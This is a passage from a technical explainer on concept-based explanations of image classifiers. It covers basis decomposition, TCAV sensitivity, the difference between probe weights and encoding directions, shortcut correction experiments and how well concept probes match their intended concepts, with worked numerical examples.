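"Cushion" leaves the shorter residual, so the method selects it first, with a coefficient of 3.4. When "sofa" is added with a coefficient of 1.5, the coefficient of "cushion" falls to 2.5, because the two concepts overlap on channel 1 and "sofa" now accounts for some of the weight there.

For a picture with the activation (1, 1, 1), the class score is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, ignoring the constant b_k. The dot product of the activation with the "cushion" vector is 1.4, so "cushion" contributes 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5. "Sofa" contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the residual contributes the remaining 2.

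Conceptual sensitivity gives different values from the decomposition for the same network. Because the score is linear, the gradient is (3, 2, 2), and the sensitivities are 3 for "sofa" and 3.4 for "cushion". Sensitivity measures the effect of a step along one vector, so each concept gets full credit for the direction they share. The decomposition divides that credit between them, because it measures how much of the score each concept accounts for once the others are in the sum.

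The credit can also be divided differently. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also fits a non-negative sum of concepts, but to the image's activations instead of the class's weights. In the toy example, (1, 1, 1) becomes 0.25 times "sofa" plus 1.25 times "cushion", with (0, 0, 1) left over. "Sofa" then contributes 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to the score and "cushion" contributes 1.25 × 3.4 = 4.25. The concepts account for 5 of the 7 points with either method, but "sofa" gets half as much credit with this one. Rankings of overlapping concepts therefore depend partly on the method.

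### Heatmaps for each concept

Each concept's contribution can also be divided among positions, because averaging and taking a weighted sum give the same result in either order. Suppose the average activation (1, 1, 1) comes from two grid cells with activations (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1).

| Part of the score | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Sofa | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
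| Residual | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Each row is a heatmap. The bottom row is the class activation map (CAM), produced by an older method that shows where the evidence for a class is but not what it consists of. The decomposition divides that map into one map per concept and one for the residual.

AlexNet and VGG16 have several nonlinear layers after the last convolution, so they have no single vector of class weights. To explain individual predictions from these networks, Zhou and colleagues replace w_k with the gradient of the class score, averaged over the grid, as in Grad-CAM, a generalisation of CAM. The decomposition then changes from image to image, and its parts add up to the Grad-CAM map, which generally does not break down the class score exactly.

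*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), criticizes CAM for reasons that also apply to these heatmaps. A cell's activations depend on a wide area of the image, and training supervises only the average over all cells, so a cell need not describe the patch directly beneath it. Enlarging the coarse grid to the size of the image also adds detail that depends on the interpolation method. The concept maps, but not the residual map, have one advantage over CAM here, because Zhou and colleagues fitted the concept vectors to labels for individual cells.

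The decompositions can show that a prediction relies on unexpected concepts. For the class "shoe shop", all the networks used "shoe", but VGG16 also used "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet used "glass" and "check-in-desk". In one picture that VGG16 correctly classified as a crosswalk, "airplane" was among the main contributions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons, but the "airplane" vector could also respond to something else, such as tarmac.

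### Probe accuracy and human ratings

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of their concept probes with mean average precision (mAP). Average precision measures how consistently a concept's probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking. mAP is the mean over all concepts.

| Network | mAP |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.625 |
| VGG16 | 0.691 |
| ResNet18 | 0.784 |
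| ResNet50 | 0.804 |

All four networks were trained on photographs of places. The results show that objects and parts are easier to read from the final convolutional layers of the deeper networks, but they don't show that the networks use these concepts.

To evaluate the explanations, Zhou and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and asked which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had up to four heatmaps highlighting the top 20% of pixels. For each network and pair of methods, they collected 200 ratings from at least 40 people. On average, people preferred basis decomposition to CAM, Grad-CAM and an explanation based on single channels with labels from Network Dissection.

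These ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems. One participant preferred the decomposition because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room", which is a judgement about locker rooms rather than the network. If a network relies on an irrelevant object, a faithful explanation will look unreasonable, and people who don't know about that reliance will rate it lower. The 20% masks also highlight equally large areas for weak and strong contributions.

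Another experiment is more useful because it tests whether explanations help people compare networks. Participants saw two networks make the same prediction, both explained by the same method. One network was always ResNet50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirrored copy of ResNet50. With basis decomposition, people tended to find ResNet50 more reasonable than the three weaker networks and rated it about equal to its mirrored copy. Basis decomposition did better than CAM but only matched or slightly beat Grad-CAM, so naming the concepts seems to have added little to a good heatmap for this purpose.

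### What an exact sum with a large residual explains

The contributions, including the residual, always add up to the class score because the residual is defined as the part of the score that the concepts don't account for. This holds for any set of vectors, including random ones, and even for an empty set, where the residual is 100%. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the explanation is good, so the size of the residual matters instead.

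For ResNet50, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9%, and conclude that the concepts in the explanation leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Their illustrated examples have lower residuals. A prediction of "topiary garden" has a residual of 46%, with "hedge" contributing 21% and six other concepts the rest, and a prediction of "living room" has a residual of 40%. The percentages in the topiary example add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the class score.

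The remaining third is still far more than chance would produce. In the last layer of ResNet50, which has 2,048 channels, the best seven of 660 random directions would account for only about 3% of the score on average. The concept vectors capture something that the network uses, but a reader who sees a list headed by "hedge" can easily assume that it covers most of the reasons for a prediction.

The residual has several possible sources. The dictionary contains only objects and parts, so it lacks other nameable concepts such as colours, materials and textures. The coefficients must be positive, so evidence against a class, such as a bed counting against "living room", also ends up in the residual. Zhou and colleagues add that some of the network's features may not correspond to any human concept, so even a vast dictionary might leave a large residual.

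A large residual matters most when two classes have similar scores. Suppose the weights for "bedroom" in the toy example are (4, 2, 0), which is 2.5 times "sofa" plus 2.5 times "cushion". The same picture then scores 6 for "bedroom" and 7 for "living room". "Sofa" and "cushion" account for all 6 points of the "bedroom" score but only 5 of the 7 points for "living room", so these two concepts alone would favour "bedroom". The residual adds the other 2 points that put "living room" ahead, so an explanation that lists only "cushion" and "sofa" leaves out the feature that decided the prediction.

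*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* checks for this directly. After fitting the concepts to an image's activations, it discards the remainder, passes the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network, and compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy on the original activations. In the toy example, the reconstruction is (1, 1, 0), which changes the prediction to "bedroom". An explanation that passes this test on most images at least captures enough of the evidence to reproduce the network's decisions.

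## Whether the direction reads the concept or produces it

In conceptual sensitivity, a step along the concept vector stands for adding the concept to the image. This is valid only if the activations move in that direction when the concept appears, and training a probe does not ensure that they do. Minimizing the log-loss finds weights that separate positives from negatives, and the best weights for this task can point in quite a different direction.

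The decoding direction is the one along which the activations best show whether a concept is present. A probe's weights are an estimate of this direction. The encoding direction is the one in which the activations move when the concept appears. Some papers call the decoding direction the filter and the encoding direction the pattern or the signal.

### Why the best weights can point elsewhere

As the earlier four-point example showed, a probe can improve by cancelling noise as well as by responding to the concept. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates this with two features. One is the target minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Their sum is the target, so the best predictor gives both a weight of 1, even though the noise is unrelated to the target.

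The same thing happens in a network when channels vary together. Suppose the activations of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with different averages but the same covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each channel and the covariance of each pair. Let d be the average positive minus the average negative. The logarithm of a normal density is −½(a − μ)·Σ⁻¹(a − μ) plus a constant, where μ is the class average. Subtracting the negatives' log-density from the positives' cancels the terms that are quadratic in a, which leaves

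log-odds = (Σ⁻¹d)·a + constant

With unlimited data, the log-loss is lowest when the probe's probabilities equal the true ones, so the optimal weights are w = Σ⁻¹d. If the two classes differ only in the concept, the encoding direction is d.

Suppose channel 1 responds to stripes and contrast, and channel 2 responds only to contrast. Stripes raise channel 1 by 1 on average and leave channel 2 unchanged, so d = (1, 0). Within each class, both channels have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because contrast drives both. Then Σ⁻¹d is (2.78, −2.22), which points along (1, −0.8), 38.7 degrees from d.

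The negative weight improves the probe by removing from channel 1 the contrast that channel 2 measures, which leaves a cleaner measure of the stripes. The table compares the two directions using the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The last column gives the conceptual sensitivity for a class whose gradient is (1, 1.5).

| Direction | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUC | Sensitivity |
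|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Decoding, (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 | −0.2 |

Adding stripes to an image raises the class score, but a step along the probe's weights lowers it because that step also reduces the activation of channel 2. If the gradient is the same for every image, the TCAV score (the share of class images with positive sensitivity) is 1 for the direction that encodes stripes and 0 for the probe's weights, which detect stripes better.

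The two directions match for every concept only if the activations vary equally in all directions. For a single concept, they match if d lies along a principal axis of the variation. With the covariance above, a concept that raised both channels equally would have d = (1, 1), and its optimal weights would point the same way.

The two directions can differ even when the channels are uncorrelated. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have equal variance and d = (1, 1), so that w also points along (1, 1). If the values of channel 1 were ten times larger, d would become (10, 1), but w would become (0.1, 1), because a channel with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The angle between d and w would then be 79 degrees, although the probe would classify every image as before.

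### Converting weights into an encoding direction

The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues (2014) showed that a linear classifier's weights reflect both the signal and whatever helps suppress noise, and gave a formula for recovering the signal's direction. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to explanations of neural networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues extended it to concept vectors in the preprint *Navigating Neural Space* (2022, last revised 2025).

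The conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance of the activations:

encoding direction ∝ Σw

*An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses it in this form to interpret a support vector machine trained on brain scans. In the two-channel example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along d again. The covariance of all the activations together works as well as the covariance within each class, because the two differ only by a term along d.

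The conversion recovers d only if the weights are close to Σ⁻¹d. Multiplying the mean difference by Σ gives (1, 0.8), which is 38.7 degrees from d, on the opposite side from Σ⁻¹d. A probe with a strong L2 penalty has weights close to the mean difference, so converting them could move the direction further from d.

With few images, the conversion can also be redundant. A probe with more weights than examples can give all positive training images one score and all negative ones another. Multiplying its weights by the covariance of those images then gives exactly the direction of the mean difference. In the earlier example with four points, this turns the maximum-margin vector (1, −0.5) back into (1, 0).

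Pahde and colleagues therefore replace the classifier with a separate linear regression for each channel, which predicts the channel's activation from the label. The slopes form the concept vector. A probe instead predicts the label from all the channels together. For yes-or-no labels, the vector is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples, which is also the direction of a balanced logistic probe's first gradient step. The method has no penalty to tune, and rescaling a channel rescales its entry in the vector by the same factor.

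### Inserted artefacts as a test

To compare the two kinds of vector, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose encoding direction they could measure, so they inserted concepts into images themselves. They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- The Pediatric Bone Age dataset contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which they sorted into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
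- FunnyBirds is a generator of artificial birds. They created ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all the other parts at random.

They trained a VGG16, a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset. They then made pairs of images that differed only in whether the concept was present. For FunnyBirds, they removed the concept by replacing its defining part with another, randomly chosen one. For each pair, they subtracted the activations of the image without the concept from those of the image with it, which gives the true encoding direction for that image. They scored each concept vector by its average cosine similarity to these differences.

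The mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. The support vector machine separated positives from negatives better, as the theory predicts. The same pattern held for ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and for probes fitted with lasso, ridge and logistic regression. Rescaling the channels before training brought the probes' weights closer to the true direction, but not as close as the mean difference.

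However, the mean difference has a built-in advantage in this test. If researchers insert an artefact into a random selection of images, the average activation for images with the artefact minus the average for images without it estimates the average paired difference, which is almost the same as the target. The result is therefore strong evidence that probe weights deviate from the encoding direction, but weaker evidence that the mean difference would do well on ordinary photographs, where concepts often appear alongside other things.

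#### Effects on TCAV scores

Pahde and colleagues first simulated a two-dimensional case in which the correct sensitivity was zero. The classifier had the weights (1, −1) and the concept moved the activations along (1, 1), so adding the concept never changed the class score. They then rotated the noise. The sensitivity along the mean difference stayed at zero, while the sensitivity along the support vector machine's weights rose and fell with the angle of the noise.

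In FunnyBirds, the defining part is the only reliable cue, so a network that classifies the birds well must use it, and the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Concept vectors computed as mean differences gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while all four kinds of probe gave scores closer to 0.5. In VGG16, for example, the probe's weights gave noisy sensitivities at positions away from the wing, and for some birds these outweighed the positive sensitivity on the wing.

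This measure ignores the sign, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, even though a 0 would imply that the defining part lowers the class score. For ResNet18, every kind of vector got a perfect result. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity being spread over the whole grid, which makes the sum less vulnerable to local noise. A simpler explanation may be that they took the activations after the final ReLU, where any single vector can only score 0 or 1, as at the last layer of any ResNet.

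#### Effects on removing shortcuts

A more practical test is whether the vector can help to correct a network. Pahde and colleagues used a method called Right Reason ClArC, which continues training with an extra penalty equal to the square of the conceptual sensitivity:

penalty = (∇h(a)·v)²

The penalty discourages the network from responding to steps along v. If v is the encoding direction of an artefact, the network should stop using the artefact.

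They tested the corrected networks on images that all contained the artefact. The table gives the networks' accuracy, with the best of the four probes in each row. The standard errors are about 0.01.

| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Best probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
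| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The gain is largest for the timestamp in VGG16. The uncorrected network had an accuracy of 0.82 on clean images, so a timestamp in just 1% of melanoma photographs had created a severe shortcut. A heatmap method attributed 62% of the evidence for the network's predictions to the timestamp before correction, compared with 54% after correction with the best probe and 26% with the mean difference.

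The mean difference did worse than a probe in one of the six cases, possibly because other useful signals were correlated with brightness. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76 for ResNet18 with the timestamp, and from 0.79 to 0.74 for EfficientNet-B0 with brightness, while the best probes in the same two cases lowered it by at most one percentage point. Penalizing a direction that carries other information will also remove some of that information.

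The advantage was much smaller for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs, such as band-aids, rulers and pen marks. All the vectors gave similar accuracy for band-aids, partly because ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 had hardly relied on band-aids to begin with.

### Learning both directions together

Pahde and colleagues start from labelled images. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* instead finds both directions for each concept without labels. It models the activation of a patch as a sum:

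a = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + noise + constant

Each s is the encoding direction of one concept, and each α is the amount of that concept in the patch. An ideal decoding direction w₁ satisfies w₁·s₁ = 1 and is at right angles to the other encoding directions and to the noise. Its score then rises by 1 for each unit of the first concept and is unaffected by the other concepts or the noise.

The model exposes a weakness of the mean difference. Suppose every patch shows exactly one of three equally common concepts, such as car, tree or sky, whose encoding directions are at right angles. The negatives for "car" are then half trees and half sky. Subtracting their average from the average car patch gives a multiple of

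s₁ − ½s₂ − ½s₃

This vector is 35 degrees from the encoding direction of "car" because it also includes the absence of trees and sky. With 20 concepts instead of three, the error would be about 13 degrees. The error is therefore largest when the negative examples come from only a few other concepts, as they do for relative concept vectors.

The paper's solution is to use only patches that contain the concept. It takes the detector's score z = w·a as an estimate of how much of the concept each patch contains, and measures how the activations vary with it:

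s ≈ cov(a, z) / var(z)

This applies the formula of Haufe and colleagues to the positive examples alone. Among car patches, trees and sky are always absent, so being a car no longer predicts their absence. But the method assumes that the amount of "car" in these patches varies independently of everything else.

The estimate also depends on the detector. If the "car" detector responds to roads, cov(a, z) will include the encoding direction of roads. During training, the method therefore penalises overlap between one concept's decoding direction and another's encoding direction. Another part of the loss uses the network's weights: it moves each patch to a point on every detector's decision boundary and rewards directions for which the network's prediction is then also uncertain.

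In a synthetic test with three concepts, two sources of noise and eight dimensions, the positives-only formula recovered the encoding directions almost perfectly when it had the true amounts of each concept. The same formula was less reliable when computed over all patches. The full method also recovered the directions without knowing the amounts, but did worse without the overlap penalty. The test data came from the model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't show that real networks satisfy them.

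With both directions, we can calculate how much a concept contributes to a class score at each position. The contribution is the amount of the concept present, measured with the decoding direction, multiplied by the change in class score per unit of the concept, measured with the encoding direction. In the earlier two-channel example, suppose the class weights are (1, 1.5) and a patch's activation, measured from a neutral baseline, is (2, 1). The patch contains 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 units of stripes, and each unit raises the class score by 1, so stripes contribute 1.2. Using the probe's weights for both steps would give 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.24.

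### The Waterbirds comparison

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with mean differences on another correction task. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to convolutional networks.

Their version of the Waterbirds dataset consists of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In all 2,066 training images, waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier could label them correctly using only the background. To prevent this, they penalised reliance on a "background" direction, which they estimated from 64 birds that each appeared on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

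The classifier on top of the frozen DINOv2 reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90% when the penalty used the mean difference, and about 80% when it used a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images. Accuracy fell as the penalised direction moved away from the mean difference.

In the two-channel example, a penalty based on the probe's weights can fail. A classifier with weights (0.8, 1) is at right angles to the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), so the penalty is zero, but adding the concept still raises the classifier's score by 0.8. The concept has no effect on the score only if the classifier's weights are at right angles to the encoding direction.

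Fel and colleagues also tested directions between and beyond the two, using a method called continuum regression. For a direction v of length 1, it maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

where R² is the squared correlation between the label and the activations' position along v, and V is the variance of the activations along v. At γ = 0, only the correlation matters, and the result is the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹d. At γ = 1, the result is the mean difference. As γ grows further, the result approaches the direction in which the activations vary most, whether or not that has anything to do with the concept.

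In the two-channel example, the decoding direction has a higher R² than the encoding direction (0.41 against 0.20), but the activations have less variance along it (0.37 against 1.25). The product of R² and variance is higher for the encoding direction, at 0.25 against 0.15. Training a probe can produce a direction along which the activations barely change, and such a direction may have little effect on the classifier on top.

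The Fisher direction did worst on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, stayed level between about 1 and 2, and then declined. With γ near 1.5, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better than with the mean difference, so the mean difference is a good choice but not uniquely the best.

### What the mean difference picks up

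In all these experiments, the researchers controlled what else differed between positives and negatives. Collections of ordinary photographs are less controlled, and the mean difference is seriously flawed there because it includes everything that is more common in one set than in the other.

Suppose channel 1 responds to dogs and channel 2 to lawns. Each response is 1 when the channel's concept is present and 0 when it is absent, plus noise with a variance of 0.09. Lawns appear in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the others. The mean difference is then (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees from the encoding direction of "dog", (1, 0).

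A least-squares probe does better here. The lawn channel varies a lot within each class, because some dog pictures have no lawn and some pictures without dogs do. Its variance is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the dog channel, and dividing each difference by the variance gives weights proportional to (1, 0.22), only 12 degrees from (1, 0). The probe partly corrects for an unbalanced set of images here, whereas in the stripes example the noise pushed its weights away from the encoding direction.

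The converted weights don't have this advantage, because the conversion turns (1, 0.22) back into (1, 0.6). Only better examples solve the problem. If lawns are equally common in both sets, the mean difference is (1, 0), apart from sampling error. Fel and colleagues explicitly assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the images used to estimate its direction.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the influence of surroundings, by using a segmentation model to cut the concept out of each image and passing only the unmasked pixels through the network. It then subtracts the average activation for segments of other concepts from the average for the concept's own segments. Elisha and colleagues chose this mean difference over a support vector machine because earlier work had found it more robust to perturbations. If the concept is a dog, segmentation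 removes the lawn around it but not its collar, even if nearly every dog in the images wears one.

Paired images avoid most of these problems, but the "true" direction then depends on how the researchers made the pairs. In FunnyBirds, Pahde and colleagues replaced a yellow beak of one shape with another beak. If the replacement is also yellow, the difference in activations reflects the change in shape but little of the colour, even though the concept includes both. For the real band-aids, they had to use estimated masks to cut them out of some photographs and paste them into others. They describe this automated evaluation as error-prone.

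Natural concepts are harder still because removing a dog from a photograph leaves a gap to fill, and filling it with grass gives a different encoding direction from filling it with a sofa. The encoding direction can also depend on the image, as the separate groups of vectors for near and distant cars suggest. An average over many pairs may therefore not describe any single image well.

### Choosing a direction for the task

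The probe's weights are the right choice for detecting a concept, outlining it or searching for images that contain it, because they cancel noise. In the two-channel example, this raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.88. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for each concept and then predict the class from those scores. For brain recordings, *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* similarly recommends converted weights for interpretation but not for prediction.

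The problem also affects the decomposition by Zhou and colleagues less than it affects TCAV. A class's weights are applied to the activations just as a probe's weights are, so writing them as a sum of concept weights expresses the class score as a sum of concept scores. This sum holds even if the activations don't move along those vectors. It would mislead only someone who took a coefficient as the effect of adding the concept to the image.

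Sensitivity testing should use the encoding direction, because the test is meant to estimate how the output would change if the concept were stronger. The best available estimate of that direction is usually the difference between the mean activations of two example sets that match in everything except the concept. Kim and colleagues' code used the weights of a support vector machine, so the signs of some of their 2018 results could change with a different estimator. If the mean difference and the classifier weights give opposite signs and the example sets are not well matched, the TCAV score is not reliable evidence either way.

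Editing also needs the encoding direction, although the decoding direction can help measure how much to change. LEACE, a 2023 method for erasing concepts, uses the probe's weights to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. In the two-channel example, with activations measured relative to their overall average, LEACE turns (2, 1) into (2, 1) − 1.2 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 1). Removing everything along the mean difference would give (0, 1) and also erase channel 1's ordinary response to contrast.

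## Whether the probe learned the intended concept

A vector labelled "horse" is useful for detection, sensitivity testing or editing only if it represents horses. Photographs of horses usually also show grass, fences or riders, and a probe can use any of these to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. A feature that predicts the concept's label without being part of the concept is spuriously correlated with that label.

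Suppose half the images in a collection show a horse, and grass appears in 90% of the horse images and 20% of the others. A probe that detects only grass correctly classifies 90% of the horse images and 80% of the others, so its accuracy is 85%. Held-out images from the same collection have the same proportions, so the probe is also about 85% accurate on them. Testing on these images can show that a probe has memorised its training images, but not that it relies on a cue common to both sets. Detecting such reliance requires images of horses on beaches and pastures without horses, which the grass detector always misclassifies.

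Most probes probably give some weight to the concept and some to features that often occur with it. *Probing the Probes* uses the term "concept alignment" for the degree to which a vector captures the intended concept. The paper distinguishes poor alignment from a simpler failure, in which the layer has no linear signal for the concept. The simpler failure can be detected from the probe's low accuracy, but a poorly aligned probe can still be accurate.

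### A probe trained on false positives

The main experiment in *Probing the Probes* tests how accurate a probe can be without any examples of its concept. For each of 148 Broden objects, the researchers followed the same steps on a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For "horse", they were:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as "horse".
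3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives as its positives and the original 50 negatives as its negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 new images with a horse and 100 without.

Hard negative mining would label these images "no", but here the second probe learns only from the first probe's mistakes. The second probe still reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe and 50% for guessing. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

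The 74% accuracy is strong evidence against using accuracy as proof of alignment, because it would look respectable in a paper that reported nothing else. The researchers go further and conclude that much of the standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, but the experiment supports this less well, for three reasons.

First, the second probe's positives are the standard probe's false positives, so they already score high on the standard probe. Suppose the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution and the standard probe is equally accurate on both classes. At 81% accuracy, the average real horse then scores 1.76 standard deviations above the average negative, and the average false positive scores 1.43 above it, about four-fifths as far. A second probe trained on these false positives could therefore come close to the standard probe's accuracy even if the standard probe's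 vector were well aligned with the horse concept and its errors came from features unrelated to horses.

Second, both probes use the same 50 negatives, so chance features of those images affect both vectors. For mean-difference vectors in a high-dimensional space, this alone can produce a high similarity. If the two sets of positives were separate random samples from the same pool as the negatives, the expected cosine would still be about 0.5. The "sink" and "toilet" pair controls for this only if those probes also used the same negatives.

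Third, a false positive doesn't always contain something that often appears with the concept. The paper's examples suggest that sky matters for "building", and roads and buildings for "car", which are spurious correlations in the usual sense. For "dog", the false positives suggest that the features of living animals matter. Cats and dogs both have fur, legs and faces, so a probe that responds to fur is too broad, but it doesn't rely on the background.

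A control could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the second probe new negatives and train a third on random images in place of the false positives. They could also sort the false positives by hand into those with similar objects and those with only similar surroundings.

The paper also tries to clean the standard vector by subtracting the part that lies along the second one:

v_cleaned = v − (v·u) u

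where v is the standard vector and u the false-positive vector, both of length 1. At a cosine of 0.62, the remainder has a length of 0.78. For "car", synthesised images based on the cleaned vector showed less vegetation and road. But subtraction removes everything the two vectors share, so for "dog" it could remove fur as well as lawns.

### Where in the image the score comes from

A localisation map shows which parts of an image produce the probe's score. The version in *Probing the Probes* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products at each grid position. It also divides the cut-off term b equally among the positions:

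map value at a position = (sum over channels of weight × activation) + b / (number of positions)

In the earlier toy layer, the weights (1, −0.5) gave the four positions scores of 3.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If b is −1, dividing it equally adds −0.25 to each position, and the map becomes 3.25, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.75. These values add up to 1, the probe's score for the flattened image. Including b matters because it can be large, and without it the map may have the same sign everywhere.

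The maps for "car" were often brightest on wheels and the road beneath them. For "building", the standard probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph. The other visual checks had not made this cue obvious. Probes trained on averaged activations responded to the corners much less. Oddly, only the corners lit up even when sky filled the whole top of the picture. The researchers suspect that the padding convolutional layers add around an image gives the network information about absolute position.

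As with the heatmaps for class scores, a bright cell doesn't prove that the cue lies directly beneath it. The maps are most convincing when they are bright far from the object, as with the corners.

### Three ways to measure alignment

*Probing the Probes* proposes three kinds of metric and applies them to five kinds of probe. The classifier probe is the standard one, and Pahde and colleagues recommend the mean difference vector. The segmentation probe learns to match its map to the object's mask, and its training images include some without the object. The mixed vector is the average of the classifier and segmentation vectors, and the joint probe minimises a weighted sum of their two losses. The researchers trained each kind once on flattened activations and once on averaged ones.

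Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random image that lacks the concept. A horse probe that relies on pasture then tends to classify images as having no horse, even when they have one, so its accuracy is about 50%.

The segmentation score is the share of the map's total positive value that falls inside the object's mask. If a map has a value of 3 on the grass, 1 on the horse and negative values elsewhere, the score is 0.25.

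Augmentation robustness measures how far a change that preserves the concept, such as flipping the image, moves the activations along the concept vector. If Δ is the change in activations and v has length 1, the robustness is

1 − average of |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖

A change of (3, 4) with v = (1, 0) gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The researchers tested flips, noise, greyscale conversion and new backgrounds.

The table gives the averages for probes trained on 50 positives and 50 negatives. In each cell, the first number is for flattened activations and the second for averaged ones.

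| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 / 0.848 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.161 / 0.186 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 / 0.823 | 0.535 / 0.539 | 0.143 / 0.155 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 / 0.728 | 0.590 / 0.607 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.831 / 0.848 | 0.571 / 0.586 | 0.193 / 0.205 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
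| Joint | 0.815 / 0.821 | 0.544 / 0.547 | 0.147 / 0.152 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

The classifier and segmentation probes rank in almost opposite orders by ordinary accuracy and by hard accuracy. The segmentation probe is the least accurate on ordinary images, but its accuracy falls the least when the background changes. Averaging improves both kinds of accuracy for every probe, even though it leaves far fewer weights to fit.

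The mean difference has the lowest hard accuracy and background robustness, which fits its known weakness on ordinary photographs. When the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class, the classifier and segmentation probes became more accurate, but the mean difference hardly improved. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to classify that picture correctly.

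Each metric also has weaknesses. The best hard accuracy is only 0.607, but part of the drop may come from the network rather than the probe. A horse pasted into an office has artificial edges and an unfamiliar setting, which could change the activations for the horse itself. The segmentation score depends on object size, because a map spread evenly over the image would score exactly the share of the image that the object covers. A score of 0.16 is therefore poor for a large building but excellent for a small bottle.

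The high robustness scores are informative only for vectors that also detect the concept. In a layer with about 100,000 activations, even a random direction would have an expected robustness of about 0.997, higher than any score in the last column.

Vectors can be meaningful even when they are poorly aligned. The researchers calculated TCAV scores for "dog" with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step along the vector raised the probability of dog breeds for about 70% of images, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. All the probes showed this pattern, so each had captured something specific to dogs.

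### Different datasets give different vectors

What else appears in pictures of a concept depends on where the pictures come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one ResNet18 scene classifier with two concept datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden, so papers that use Broden usually mix them.

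For each of 32 concepts that were common enough in both ADE20k and Pascal, one study fitted a separate vector on each dataset. The probes worked well on held-out images from their own dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.09. The highest was 0.27, for "ceiling". For "sofa", the similarity was −0.01, even though both probes had an AUC above 0.9.

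Differences between the two datasets' photographs are a plausible explanation. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

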